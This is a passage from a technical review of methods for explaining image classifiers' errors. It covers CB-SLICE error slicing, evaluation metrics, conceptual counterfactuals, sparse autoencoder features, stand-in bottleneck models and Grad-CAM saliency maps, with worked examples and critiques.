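Konforti and colleagues tested the parts of their objective on the jointly trained MNIST-Sum model. The mixture with both penalties gave the best and most consistent results. In another test, replacing the mixture with a single linear layer made the two classifiers up to about 10 percentage points less accurate.

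The user also has to choose the number of slices. Konforti and colleagues tried several values and kept the number of slices and the λ that made the two classifiers most accurate, which gave 7 to 16 slices per model. On MNIST-Sum, the loss levelled off at about five to ten slices, roughly where agreement with the known error groups also stopped improving. They suggest using this point to choose the number when the true groups are unknown. They show this pattern on one artificial dataset with nine concepts, so it may be less clear on photographs with a hundred.

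### Choosing the concepts that describe a slice

The explanation of a slice consists of its keyword-concepts, five in Konforti and colleagues' examples. CB-SLICE finds them with a second intervention score, the expected change in slice assignment, or ECSA:

ECSA_i(x) = (1 − ĉ_i) · D(P₀ ‖ P) + ĉ_i · D(P₁ ‖ P).

P is the image's slice probabilities, and P₀ and P₁ are the same probabilities after setting concept i to absent or present. The method averages the score over the slice's images and keeps the concepts with the highest averages. It then reports each of these concepts as present or absent based on its average prediction across the slice, giving more weight to images that clearly belong there.

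The formula for ECSA looks almost the same as the one for ranking concepts, ECTP, but ECSA measures whether changing a concept would move an image to another slice, regardless of its label, while ECTP measures whether the change would alter the label. For example, suppose one slice contains landbirds in front of a lake and another contains landbirds in front of an ocean, all mislabelled "waterbird". Changing "lake" to absent and "ocean" to present could move an image from the first slice to the second without correcting its label. Both backgrounds would be good keywords for distinguishing the slices, but the keywords alone would not show that either background caused an error.

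Conversely, a misread concept that caused every error could be missing from every explanation. All the slices would have similar values for it, so changing it would hardly affect which slice an image belongs to. The earlier filter would favour such a concept if the encoder's prediction of it was uncertain, but the filter only determines which concepts enter the grouping and does not affect the final list.

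Konforti and colleagues describe their keywords as faithful because the label depends directly on the concept predictions. That dependence holds for the concept predictions as a whole, and it doesn't show that the five keywords of a slice account for its errors. An analyst can check whether they do by applying the true-concept test to those five concepts only.

### Deciding which slices to inspect first

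Some slices contain leftover errors with little in common. CB-SLICE therefore gives each slice an informativeness score that combines its coherence and compactness, with a penalty for very small slices.

Coherence measures whether the model gives the members of a slice the same wrong label. If p_l is the share of the slice that the model labelled l, and L is now the number of labels, then

MC = 1 − H(p) / ln L, where H(p) = −Σ p_l ln p_l.

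MC is 1 if all the images received the same wrong label and 0 if the wrong labels are spread evenly. Compactness, SC, is the average cosine similarity between the logits of the members and the centre of the slice. It is 1 if they all point in the same direction. The full score is

SI = ρ · ½ · (MC + (1 + SC) / 2), with ρ = 1 − exp(−N / τ).

N is the size of the slice, with partial members counted as fractions, and τ sets how strongly the score penalises small slices. For example, if MC = 1, SC = 0.8 and τ = 5, a slice with 12 members scores 0.86, while one with two members scores 0.31.

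In a task with two labels, a slice can have high coherence without being meaningful. Every image in a slice is an error, so every image the classifier labels "waterbird" must be a landbird. Any slice that contains only landbirds therefore has an MC of 1, even if the birds have nothing else in common. Only the compactness term can then distinguish a meaningful slice from a mixed one.

The score also leaves out the images that the model labelled correctly, which are needed to compute an error rate. Misclassified landbirds, for example, might share a short bill only because most landbirds have one. To check whether the keywords mark an error slice, the analyst has to find all the validation images with those concept values, including the correctly labelled ones, and compare their error rate with that of the rest of the class.

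Zhang et al. include this kind of check in their method, which describes possible error groups in words. A vision-language model rates how well each object in the images fits a description, and a program tests whether errors become more frequent as the fit improves. The check rejected "very distant cars" as an explanation for an object detector's mistakes because errors did not consistently increase with the fit. There were too few examples of "cars occluded severely by trees" to decide whether that description explained the mistakes. CB-SLICE could apply the same test to the concept combinations it reports.

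### Measuring agreement with the known error groups

To test whether CB-SLICE finds real error groups, Konforti and colleagues used the four datasets in which these groups are known. They report two measures. Precision@10, which comes from Eyuboglu and colleagues, looks at the ten images that fit a slice best. For a known group G_i and a discovered slice S_j, P₁₀(G_i, S_j) is the share of these ten images that belong to G_i. Each known group is paired with the slice for which this share is highest, and the measure is the average over the m known groups:

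Precision@10 = (1/m) Σ max_j P₁₀(G_i, S_j).

Matched group frequency, or MGF, uses the same pairs but looks at whole slices. It is the average share of each matched slice that belongs to its known group:

MGF = (1/m) Σ |S_match(i) ∩ G_i| / |S_match(i)|.

For example, suppose a slice holds 40 images, and 20 of them are waterbirds on land, including the ten best-fitting images. This slice contributes 1.0 to Precision@10 but only 0.5 to MGF.

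The table shows the results for jointly trained bottleneck models, with Precision@10 first and MGF second. HiBug2 (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) looks for attributes on which a model often fails. The version that Konforti and colleagues used searches combinations of up to three concepts and keeps those on which the model's accuracy is below average.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
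| Waterbirds | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 |

CB-SLICE has the highest values in nearly every comparison, but its lead in Precision@10 is sometimes small. With sequentially trained models, it scored 0.78 on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 0.07 over five runs, against 0.72 for Domino. On MetaShift it scored 0.82, slightly below the 0.83 of GEORGE, a method that clusters the images of each class by the network's internal activations. CB-SLICE's lead in MGF is much larger in most cases. Replacing the image network in the Waterbirds models with a deeper one, DenseNet-121, hardly changed CB-SLICE's Precision@10, but its MGF fell to 0.66 with joint training.

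Neither measure covers recall, the share of a known group that a method finds. A slice containing only ten waterbirds on land would score perfectly for that group even if the model had misclassified another hundred. Konforti and colleagues accept that MGF favours many small slices and consider this desirable, because a broad group such as blond men may contain several distinct failures. Zhang et al. leave recall out because the result depends heavily on how one matches slices to known groups. A method may split one group into several slices or merge two groups into one slice.

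Recall can nevertheless show how much of a group a method misses. In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) measured recall for their own method on NICO++, a dataset of photographs in which they created 30 rare groups. The method's Precision@10 was 0.62, but its best-matching slices contained on average only 34% of a group. For Domino, the figures were 0.27 and 15%.

Yenamandra and colleagues also note that Precision@10 doesn't measure whether a method ranks the relevant slices near the top of its list. This matters for CB-SLICE, which produced 15 slices for the jointly trained MNIST-Sum model, where only two error groups are known. The other slices don't add to the score, although one of them may be a real failure that nobody planted, such as the misread threes. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by also testing Domino on simulated classifiers whose errors outside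 the planted group were random, so there was probably no other failure to find.

### The advantage of searching only among errors

CB-SLICE groups only misclassified images, whereas the competing methods group all images. Konforti and colleagues give this as a likely reason for CB-SLICE's higher Precision@10. They do not measure how much it contributes, but the calculations below estimate this from the group sizes and accuracies in their paper.

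On Waterbirds, the jointly trained model misclassified about 8 landbirds on land, 30 landbirds on water, 16 waterbirds on land and 41 waterbirds on water. The two known error groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, make up about 46 of the 95 errors (48%) but only 199 of the 3,696 validation images (5%).

A method that searches among the errors thus has a large advantage. If it put errors into slices at random, about 32% of each slice would be landbirds on water and 17% would be waterbirds on land, which gives an MGF of 0.24, the same as Domino's. Random slices of all the images would have an MGF of about 0.03.

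An even simpler method, which needs no clustering or concepts, is to sort the errors by their true label. Of the 38 misclassified landbirds, 30 were on water, and of the 57 misclassified waterbirds, 16 were on land. The average of the two shares is 0.53, more than twice Domino's MGF. The same calculation is possible for MetaShift and MNIST-Sum, but not for CelebA, because the paper does not give the number of women with and without lipstick.

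| Dataset | Random slices of errors | Errors sorted by true label | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| MetaShift | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

All values are MGF for jointly trained models. Sorting by true label beats Domino on all three datasets. Eyuboglu and colleagues similarly found in their own tests that, when a misleading correlation caused the errors, simply dividing the images by true and predicted label outperformed Domino's mixture in Precision@10. Konforti and colleagues did not include this division as a baseline.

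A high Precision@10 is also easier to reach among errors. Ten random sets of ten Waterbirds errors would score about 0.44 on average, since the measure uses the best-matching set for each known group. Four random sets of ten images from the whole validation set would score about 0.07. Both methods do far better than chance, but the difference of 0.37 between these chance scores is larger than the difference of 0.21 between the methods' own scores.

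Searching only among errors is sensible, since an analyst who has true labels can always set aside the images the classifier labelled correctly. But this restriction doesn't depend on using concepts, so Domino or any other clustering method could also be run on the errors alone.

### Numbers of slices and familiar groups

The two methods also used different numbers of slices on Waterbirds, ten for CB-SLICE and four for Domino. Konforti and colleagues chose Domino's number with the silhouette score, which favours compact and well-separated clusters. By default, Domino instead fits 25 slices and returns those in which the predicted labels differ most from the true ones.

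The number of slices strongly affects MGF. If Domino divides 3,696 images into four slices, each contains 924 on average. Even if one slice of that size contained all 155 landbirds on water, they would make up only 17% of it. The effect on Precision@10 is probably smaller. With random sets of ten errors, the expected score rises from about 0.37 for four sets to 0.44 for ten sets.

The mix of images also matters. Yenamandra and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 1.0 for Domino on the standard Waterbirds test set, where landbirds and waterbirds each appear equally often on land and on water. Konforti and colleagues instead drew validation images that matched the training data, so the known groups were rare. This is closer to the situation of a developer with only one biased collection of images, and it makes the task harder for any method that has to find these groups among thousands of correctly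 labelled images.

The other difference concerns the concepts. The four background concepts and the label together define the known groups exactly in Waterbirds, as do the digit and colour concepts in MNIST-Sum. CB-SLICE uses the model's predictions of these concepts and, through L_true, also learns from their true values. Konforti and colleagues also used the true values to choose the number of slices. Sorting the Waterbirds errors by true label and true background would give a perfect score on both measures.

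That person would have to know in advance to sort by background, and choosing that attribute from 116 concepts is the difficult part. Having the true concepts is not enough, since HiBug2 scored only 0.25 on Waterbirds even when Konforti and colleagues gave it the same concept labels. However, they let it search across both classes and all images, where a combination such as "forest background" mainly covers landbirds that the model labelled correctly. HiBug2 was therefore at the same disadvantage as Domino.

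Real failures may depend on an attribute that nobody thought to include. Konforti and colleagues' experiments do not show what happens in that case. If the background were left out, the bird attributes alone might still separate some of the errors, but no keyword could name the background.

The remaining advantage is the margin over sorting errors by their true label, which in MGF is 0.23 on Waterbirds, 0.14 on MetaShift and 0.28 on MNIST-Sum. The concepts therefore seem to separate errors within a class, such as misclassified waterbirds on land from the more numerous ones on water. Some of the margin may come from using the true background labels and from fitting and scoring the slices on the same images. Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted Domino on one set of images and scored it on another.

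Two experiments would narrow this down. The first is to run Domino and the other methods on only the misclassified images, with the same number of slices as CB-SLICE. The second is to remove the background concepts from the grouping step but keep them in the model, then check whether waterbirds on land still get their own slice.

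## How can concepts explain a classifier that was not built to predict them?

CB-SLICE works only on concept bottleneck models, but most classifiers are ordinary networks. To explain an ordinary network's errors through concepts, an analyst can search its activations for concepts from a prepared list, or use a second program to learn features from the activations and have people name those features. The analyst can also train a concept bottleneck model on the same data and diagnose that model instead.

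### Searching for a change that corrects the label

*Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) introduces a method that starts with a prepared list of concepts. For a misclassified image, it looks for a small change in those concepts that would have produced the right label. In the paper's example, a network labels a zebra "African hunting dog". Adding the concept "stripes" to the network's activations makes "zebra" more likely, so the method explains the error as the network not detecting stripes strongly enough.

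The method splits the network at one layer. The lower part b turns the image x into activations b(x), and the upper part t turns these into class probabilities. For each concept, Abid and colleagues used about 100 images with the concept and 100 without it to learn a concept activation vector c_i, here of length 1, by Kim and colleagues' method. The linear classifier behind this vector also gives a detector score

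s_i = c_i · b(x) + φ_i,

where φ_i is a constant. The score is positive if the detector finds the concept in the image.

Their list had 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. They dropped the two whose detectors were less than 70% accurate on new images. They then multiplied each vector by d_i, the highest detector score among the images used to learn the concept. One unit of "redness" is therefore the largest amount of redness in those images.

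The search chooses a weight w_i for each concept so as to minimise

L(y, t(b(x) + Σ w_i d_i c_i)) + α Σ |w_i| + β √(Σ w_i²).

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the true label y. The second term, with α = 0.1, sets most weights to zero, so the explanation contains only a few concepts. The third term, with β = 0.01, slightly penalizes large weights.

Each weight also has limits. If the detector finds a concept in the image, the search may remove it but not add more of it. If the detector does not find it, the search may add it but not remove it. An absent concept can rise at most to the highest score in the concept's images, which gives the upper limit (d_i − s_i) / d_i. The lower limit for a present concept is (m_i − s_i) / d_i, where m_i is the lowest score. (The published formula divides by m_i instead, which would make the limit positive, so this is probably a slip.)

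An invented example with two classes shows how the penalties and limits work. The zebra's score starts 1.5 points below the hunting dog's.

| Concept | Detector score | Highest and lowest score | Allowed weights | Change in the zebra's lead per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | −0.5 (absent) | 2.0 and −2.0 | 0 to 1.25 | +3 |
| Polka dots | +1.0 (present) | 2.0 and −1.5 | −1.25 to 0 | −1 |
| Grass | +0.8 (present) | 2.0 and −2.0 | −1.4 to 0 | +2 |

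The search raises "stripes" to its limit of 1.25, which puts the zebra 2.25 points ahead and gives it a probability of about 90%. Removing polka dots would raise the probability further, but the loss would fall by slightly less than the penalty of 0.1 per unit, so the polka-dot weight stays at zero. More grass would also help, but the detector already finds grass in the image. The explanation is therefore "too few stripes".

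The limits treat a concept as either present or absent. If the detector had scored the zebra's faint stripes just above zero, the search could not have added stripes, and the explanation would have had to use other concepts. Abid and colleagues suggest loosening this rule by raising the threshold for "present".

The method needs the true label, so it can explain known errors but not detect new ones. It also needs access to the network's activations and a list of concepts with example images. It does not need the training data or any retraining, and it takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on one processor.

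### Tests on twenty planted correlations

To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each training set, one class always appeared with the same concept. For example, every dog in one set was in snow. For each network, they then took 50 misclassified images of that animal without the concept and checked whether the concept was among the three with the highest scores.

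| Method | Planted concept in the top three | Typical rank of the planted concept |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual counterfactuals | 95% | 1.9 |
| The same, adding one concept at a time | 91% | 2.0 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.6 |
| Conceptual counterfactuals on networks without a planted correlation | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.7 |
| Slope in the concept's direction | 0.3% | 76.5 |

CoCoX is an earlier method that also looks for concept changes that would alter a label. *CX-ToM* (2021) describes its central idea, the "fault-line", as a minimal set of concepts that moves the prediction from one class to another. A program extracts these concepts from the training images. Abid and colleagues could not find a published implementation of the algorithm or its settings, so they wrote their own version with a different solver and without a separate set of concepts for each class. The 73% may therefore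 understate the original method's performance.

The joint search over all concepts did little better than the simpler method of testing one concept at a time. The simpler method did better on seven of the 20 networks, worse on six and equally well on seven. Most of the difference in the averages comes from a single network, trained on dogs with chairs, where the joint search scored 98% and the simpler method 36%. Without that network, both average about 94%.

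The number of networks, 20, is also a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of test images. Abid and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, which is linear, and used concept vectors from the activations that feed into it. Adding a given amount of "snow" therefore changes a network's class scores by the same amounts in every image. The 50 images for each network differ in their starting scores and limits, but they are far from 50 independent tests. The set-up also confines the planted correlation to one known layer, whereas a fully trained network could store it in many layers.

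In the networks without a planted correlation, the concept usually ranked low. One exception was "water", which ranked in the top three for 66% of the bird images. Birds often appear near water in ordinary photographs, so this network may have learned the link from unmanipulated data.

Abid and colleagues also weakened the correlations, and the method still found the planted concept in most scenarios when only about 20% of the class's training images contained it. The planted concept has to be on the list of concepts, though. When "bed" was left off, the method could only suggest related concepts such as "sofa" and "headboard".

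### A correction is not always the cause

An answer counts as right in the tests if the planted concept is in the top three. This assumes that the missing concept caused the error, which is not true of every image. The network trained on elephants with buildings mislabelled 28% of elephants without a building and 18% of those with one. If elephants without buildings are otherwise no harder to recognise, about two thirds of the errors on them would have happened anyway. Yet the method put "building" in the top three for every misclassified elephant.

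This happens because adding "building" raises the elephant score regardless of what had lowered it. The result shows that the network associates elephants with buildings, but it does not show that a missing building caused a particular error. The explanation is more convincing for dogs and snow, because the network mislabelled 88% of the dogs without snow and 24% of those with it. An analyst can make the same comparison for any suggested concept, given enough labelled images with and without it.

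Abid and colleagues also describe a version for systematic errors, which explains a whole set of mistakes at once. It finds one set of weights that minimises the average loss, and it limits those weights by averaging the limits for the individual images. Averaging weakens the rule against adding concepts that are already present. For example, if half of the dogs are in water, the upper limit for "water" is zero for their images but positive for the others. The average is positive, so the search may explain all the errors by a lack of water, including errors on images of dogs standing in water.

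### Skin conditions and chest X-rays

Abid and colleagues then applied the method to medical images. They trained a network to recognise 114 skin conditions and added eight concepts to the list, including blur, skin hair and dark skin. For allergic contact dermatitis, the training data contained 259 images of the lightest skin types but only 24 of the darkest. In 23 of 24 misclassified test images of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help the network predict the correct label.

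This fits the imbalance in the data. However, the network was only 20% accurate overall, so it also failed on most images of light skin. Showing that dark skin made errors more likely would require comparing error rates by skin type within this condition.

The other medical test used a network that detects a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Its training images, from one US hospital, all showed the chest from the front or back. Abid and colleagues selected 150 misclassified images, taken from the side, from another hospital. The concept "lateral view" had the largest negative score in all 150, meaning that removing it would do the most to move the network's prediction toward the correct label.

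The result is plausible because the network had never seen a side view. But if Abid and colleagues again used the last, linear layer, removing "lateral view" would always push the prediction in the same direction. It could correct missed collapsed lungs or false alarms, but not both. So the 150 errors would all be of one kind, and the perfect score would mostly reflect a single fact about the network.

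A dermatologist judged the skin explanations plausible, and the X-ray result matched what cardiologists would expect. Plausibility is a weak test, though, because the method also suggested "water" and "ashcan" for some skin images. Abid and colleagues think the vectors for these concepts may resemble relevant skin textures, and advise users to ignore such suggestions. But a user who ignores every odd concept will see only explanations that look sensible, whether or not they are right.

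### Concept vectors that capture something else

This kind of explanation also depends on whether the vector called "snow" really represents snow. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this for 148 concepts in a standard image network. For each concept, they trained an ordinary detector and collected images that it wrongly marked as containing the concept. They then trained a second detector to separate these false alarms from other images without the concept.

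The second detector never saw an example of the concept, but it recognised the concept in new images with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary detector. The two vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", different concepts that often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary detector's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the concept.

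Abid and colleagues kept any concept whose detector was at least 70% accurate. An average detector that had never been shown its concept would pass this threshold, although the two studies used different networks and image sets. A vector for "snow" might therefore partly represent mountains or bright light, and adding it could correct a label because of the mountains or light. The test with planted correlations is some evidence against this, since the method usually found the right concept among 168, but a vector that mixes snow with mountains would also have passed that test.

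### Using parts of the image as concepts

A concept list takes work to prepare, and the true cause may not be on it. Aghaeipoor, Asgarian and Sabokrou (2023), in *A Unified Concept-Based System for Local, Global, and Misclassification Explanations*, avoided the list by treating image segments as concepts. For each class, they cut 50 training images into 50 segments each. They then retrained a copy of the original network to separate the class from all others, using whole images, single segments on a black background, and 1,300 images of other classes.

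This new network scores each segment of a test image by how strongly it indicates the class, and the three highest-scoring segments explain the prediction for that image. To describe the class in general, the system clusters the top segments from 20 images and shows examples from the three largest clusters. For "police van", these clusters show the word "police", the front of the van with the logo, and a tyre.

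An analyst explains an error by comparing the two sets. In one example, the network labelled a dog "tiger cat", and the top segments showed striped parts of the dog's body and its front paws. In another, the network labelled a bus "police van", and the top segments showed the windscreen, bumper, headlight and tyre. When the network failed to recognise a police van, the top segments contained neither the logo nor any vehicle parts.

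The evidence for these explanations is a few pictures, showing one missed object and one false alarm for each of three classes. Aghaeipoor and colleagues also measured how well the segments account for the original network's predictions, by adding them to a blank image in order of importance. Their system scored 0.71, where higher is better, against 0.64 for the best competitor, SHAP. But they used 1,000 random images, so the result is only weak evidence about misclassified ones.

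The segments also come without names, so a person has to decide whether a piece of a dog matters for its stripes, its colour or its shape. The scores come from the retrained network, which may respond to different parts of the image than the original network did.

### Learning features first and naming them later

Sparse autoencoders offer a more recent way to work without a list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct the activations of another network. It turns the activations z into a much longer list of numbers h, most of which are zero, and then turns h back into an approximation of z. In the standard version, training minimises

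‖ẑ − z‖² + λ Σ |h_m|,

where ẑ is the reconstruction and λ sets how strongly the second term pushes the numbers towards zero. *Position* (2025) gives the reasoning behind this design: a whole dataset may contain a great many concepts, but a single image or sentence contains only a few. Each number in h is called a feature, and ideally it is active only when one particular concept is present.

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses such features to predict when CLIP and similar models will misclassify an image. Its autoencoder has 49,152 features. For each image, the 300 with the highest average activation are passed to a classifier. This classifier predicts whether the model's label is correct and, if not, whether the image was normal, corrupted or altered by an attacker. The autoencoder first learns to reconstruct activations, the classifier then learns to predict failures, and finally both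 train together.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, FailSAE separated correct from incorrect labels with a score of 0.814, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best competing method, which does not use concepts, scored 0.776. ORCA, which relies on a prepared list of concepts, scored at most 0.605. ORCA's lower score does not prove that learned features are better than listed concepts, because FailSAE also trains on many examples of failures, while ORCA follows fixed rules.

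Ma and colleagues also compared the 1,000 features that were most often active in correctly classified images with the 1,000 most often active in errors. They call a feature class-specific if the images that activate it most strongly come from few classes, and ambiguous if they come from many. For correctly classified images, 703 of the features were class-specific, compared with 586 for errors on normal images, 616 for errors on corrupted images and 627 for errors on attacked images.

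They interpret this as a loss of class-specific concepts when the model fails. But the last training stage had already adjusted the features to distinguish failures from successes, so some difference was to be expected. The result also describes errors in general and doesn't show what a particular group of errors has in common.

The distinction between class-specific and ambiguous features is a problem for explaining error slices. A lake can appear behind many kinds of animals, so a "lake background" feature would count as ambiguous, along with image style and noise. But this kind of concept explains the errors on Waterbirds.

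Most features are also hard to name. Ma and colleagues examined the 5% with the highest average activation and found a concept consistent with a class in 25.5% of them, and in 44.1% of the top 1%. For an autoencoder without the failure training, the figures were 18.6% and 23.8%. The remaining features may still represent backgrounds or textures, which this criterion would miss.

A feature's name can also be wrong even when it looks obvious. People usually name a feature after the parts of images where it is most active, but these networks mix information from the whole image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature that was most active on a patch of floor, although spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture had triggered it. They traced each activation back to the parts of the image that produced it.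 In one late layer of a CLIP model, about 14 of the 100 features they inspected were active away from the parts that triggered them.

### Linking learned features to errors

When an autoencoder has thousands of features, the analyst has to find the few that matter for a given error. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for this task. The paper tests it on a model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which exactly eight are active for each token (a word or part of a word).

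To study technology articles that the model labelled "business", the user selects these two labels. For each feature, the tool calculates the share of articles activating it that have this error, then ranks the features by that share. The user reads examples of text that activate the top features and works out what the examples have in common.

Five doctoral students tried the tool, each spending 30 minutes on the news model. They found the rankings helpful, but some features had no clear meaning or behaved unpredictably on new text. Since the tool showed only short excerpts, the students sometimes could not tell whether the model or the article's label was wrong. A feature's meaning could also depend on how strongly it activated. One feature was most active on mentions of nuclear weapons and more weakly active on international conflict in general, but the ranking treats both alike.

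Kerrigan and colleagues note that their rankings show correlation, not cause. A feature may be active in many misclassified articles without affecting the label. One can test whether it affects the label by switching it off and recomputing the output, which is similar to an intervention in a bottleneck model.

Ma and colleagues describe a photograph of a truck that CLIP labelled "automobile". When they set the features associated with "automobile" to zero, the label changed to "truck". This shows that the features influenced the label, but it hardly explains the error, because removing the evidence for a class usually makes that class less likely.

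A more informative test is to switch off a feature that does not define the class. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven ImageNet classes with known spurious correlations and found the misleading cue among the most influential features in each. Switching off one such feature made the network rely less on the cue, with little loss of overall accuracy. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search for such cues by looking for features that strongly influence a class in the network but rarely occur with it in unbiased images. This search requires images in which the correlation does not hold, which a developer may not have.

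Another approach is to have a model name the concepts directly, as a trained generator does in *S²COPE* (2026). On a set of skin images in which coloured stickers often accompany harmless lesions, the generator proposed "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch" without being given any information about the stickers. *S²COPE* then used labels for the stickers to choose which of the generated concepts to act on, so this step still required some knowledge of the problem.

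### Training a bottleneck model as a stand-in

An analyst could instead train a concept bottleneck model on the same data and diagnose it with CB-SLICE. Konforti and colleagues defend using a separate model, noting that other researchers increasingly do the same. The analyst can then use named concepts and exact interventions, but is studying the bottleneck model's errors rather than the original classifier's.

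Their own results show how much the errors can differ. They trained an ordinary network and two bottleneck models on each dataset, all using the same type of image network. The table gives each model's accuracy on groups that are rare in the training data.

| Group (validation images) | Ordinary network | Sequential bottleneck | Joint bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (44) | 75.0% | 47.7% | 63.6% |
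| Landbirds on water (155) | 83.2% | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Dogs indoors (50) | 76.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% |
| Cats outdoors (50) | 68.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% |
| Blond men (182) | 95.6% | 76.9% | 69.8% |

The ordinary network mislabelled 11 of the 44 waterbirds on land, and the sequential model mislabelled 23. The ordinary network therefore correctly labelled at least 12 of the 23 birds that the sequential model got wrong. It also correctly labelled at least 14 of the 26 indoor dogs and at least 34 of the 42 blond men that the sequential model mislabelled. These are minimums because they assume that the sequential model mislabelled every image that the ordinary network did.

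The models made 26 and 28 errors on landbirds in front of water. Even if the counts were equal, the models could have failed on different birds or for different reasons.

Part of the gap may come from differences in training. The ordinary network made 25 passes through the Waterbirds images, while the sequential model's encoder made 300, its label predictor another 150, and the joint model 400. Rounding the concept values may also have slightly reduced the bottleneck models' accuracy. A more closely matched stand-in might make errors more like the ordinary network's.

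The choice of network matters too. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) found that three other image models, DinoV2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the correlation between bird and background in Waterbirds. If the original were one of these, a stand-in that relied on the background would point to a problem the original does not have.

Making a stand-in model easier to explain can change how it works. In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Dominici, Giannini and colleagues (2024) trained a bottleneck model that can propose the concept changes needed to reach a different label. Training the model to do this and classify at the same time made it rely on fewer important concepts. This simplifies the explanations, but a stand-in that uses fewer concepts may resemble the original classifier less.

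A diagnosis of the stand-in can show that the data allow a certain mistake. If the stand-in labels landbirds "waterbird" because it takes them for medium-sized birds on a lake, then size and background together predict the label in the training data, and another network could learn the same rule. The diagnosis does not show that the original network learned it, since the original has no unit for size and may respond directly to the water or to something not on the concept list.

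The analyst can treat the stand-in's explanation as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. They can first check whether the two models misclassify the same images, then whether the original misclassifies landbirds more often when the stand-in predicts that they are medium-sized and on a lake. If it does, the analyst can learn a vector for "medium size" from the original's activations, reduce it in the activations for the misclassified images, and see whether the original then classifies them correctly. The earlier doubts about what a concept vector represents also apply to this last step, but it tests the network whose errors need explaining.

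The stand-in can also be made more like the original. Konforti and colleagues note that a bottleneck model can be built on top of an existing network. This model predicts concepts from the original's activations, although its label predictor is still new. That predictor could also learn from the labels the original gives, including the wrong ones, instead of the true labels. The share of the original's errors that the stand-in reproduces on new images would then show how far a diagnosis of the stand-in might apply to the original.

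## What does a saliency map show about an error, and what does it leave out?

To explain the original network without a stand-in model, an analyst can compute a saliency map for each image the network misclassifies. The map shows where in the image the network responded, but not which property of that region mattered.

### How to compute a gradient map and a Grad-CAM map

The simplest map consists of the derivatives of a class score with respect to the pixels. If F_c(x) is the score that a network gives to class c for the image x, the gradient map is

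M(x) = |∇ₓ F_c(x)|.

Because of the absolute value, a pixel whose brightening would raise the score looks the same as one whose brightening would lower it.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes several variants. SmoothGrad averages the derivatives over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Integrated Gradients turns a blank image, often a black one, into the real one step by step. It adds up each pixel's derivatives along the way and multiplies the total by the difference between the pixel's real and blank values. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

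Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the network has condensed the image into a coarse grid. The layer contains many feature maps, each of which records where on the grid one learned pattern appears. Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, give the calculation in two steps. The first finds a weight for each feature map Aᵏ by averaging the derivatives of the class score S_c over the Z positions of the grid:

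α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂S_c / ∂Aᵏ_ij.

The second adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

I(x) = ReLU(Σ α_k Aᵏ).

The program then stretches the grid to the size of the image, so Grad-CAM maps show soft patches rather than fine detail. The following invented example computes a map for "waterbird" on a grid with four positions. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of feature maps, and few of them match a property as neatly as the ones in this example.

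| Position | Plumage (weight 0.5) | Water (weight 0.2) | Trees (weight −0.6) | Webbed feet (weight 0.8) | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 (total −1.2) |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

The saliency map is brightest at the top right, where the bird's body is. The trees at the top left lower the score, but the map shows that area as if it had no effect.

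### One misclassified bird, read both ways

Konforti and colleagues found a group of landbirds in front of water that their model labelled "waterbird" after wrongly predicting "medium size". Suppose that a Grad-CAM map of one of these birds is brightest on its body, as in the example above. (The map is hypothetical, but the concept prediction is real.)

This map suggests that the network used the bird and not the lake, which may reassure a developer who suspects the background. But it could look much the same whether the bird's colour, shape, pattern or size misled the network. The concept prediction points to the size. Together with the true label, it also shows that the encoder got the size wrong, whereas a bright area doesn't show whether the network interpreted that area correctly.

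Heatmaps show where a model detects something but not what it detects there, which *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) calls a fundamental problem. The problem matters most when a person looking at the bright area sees something different from what the model responded to.

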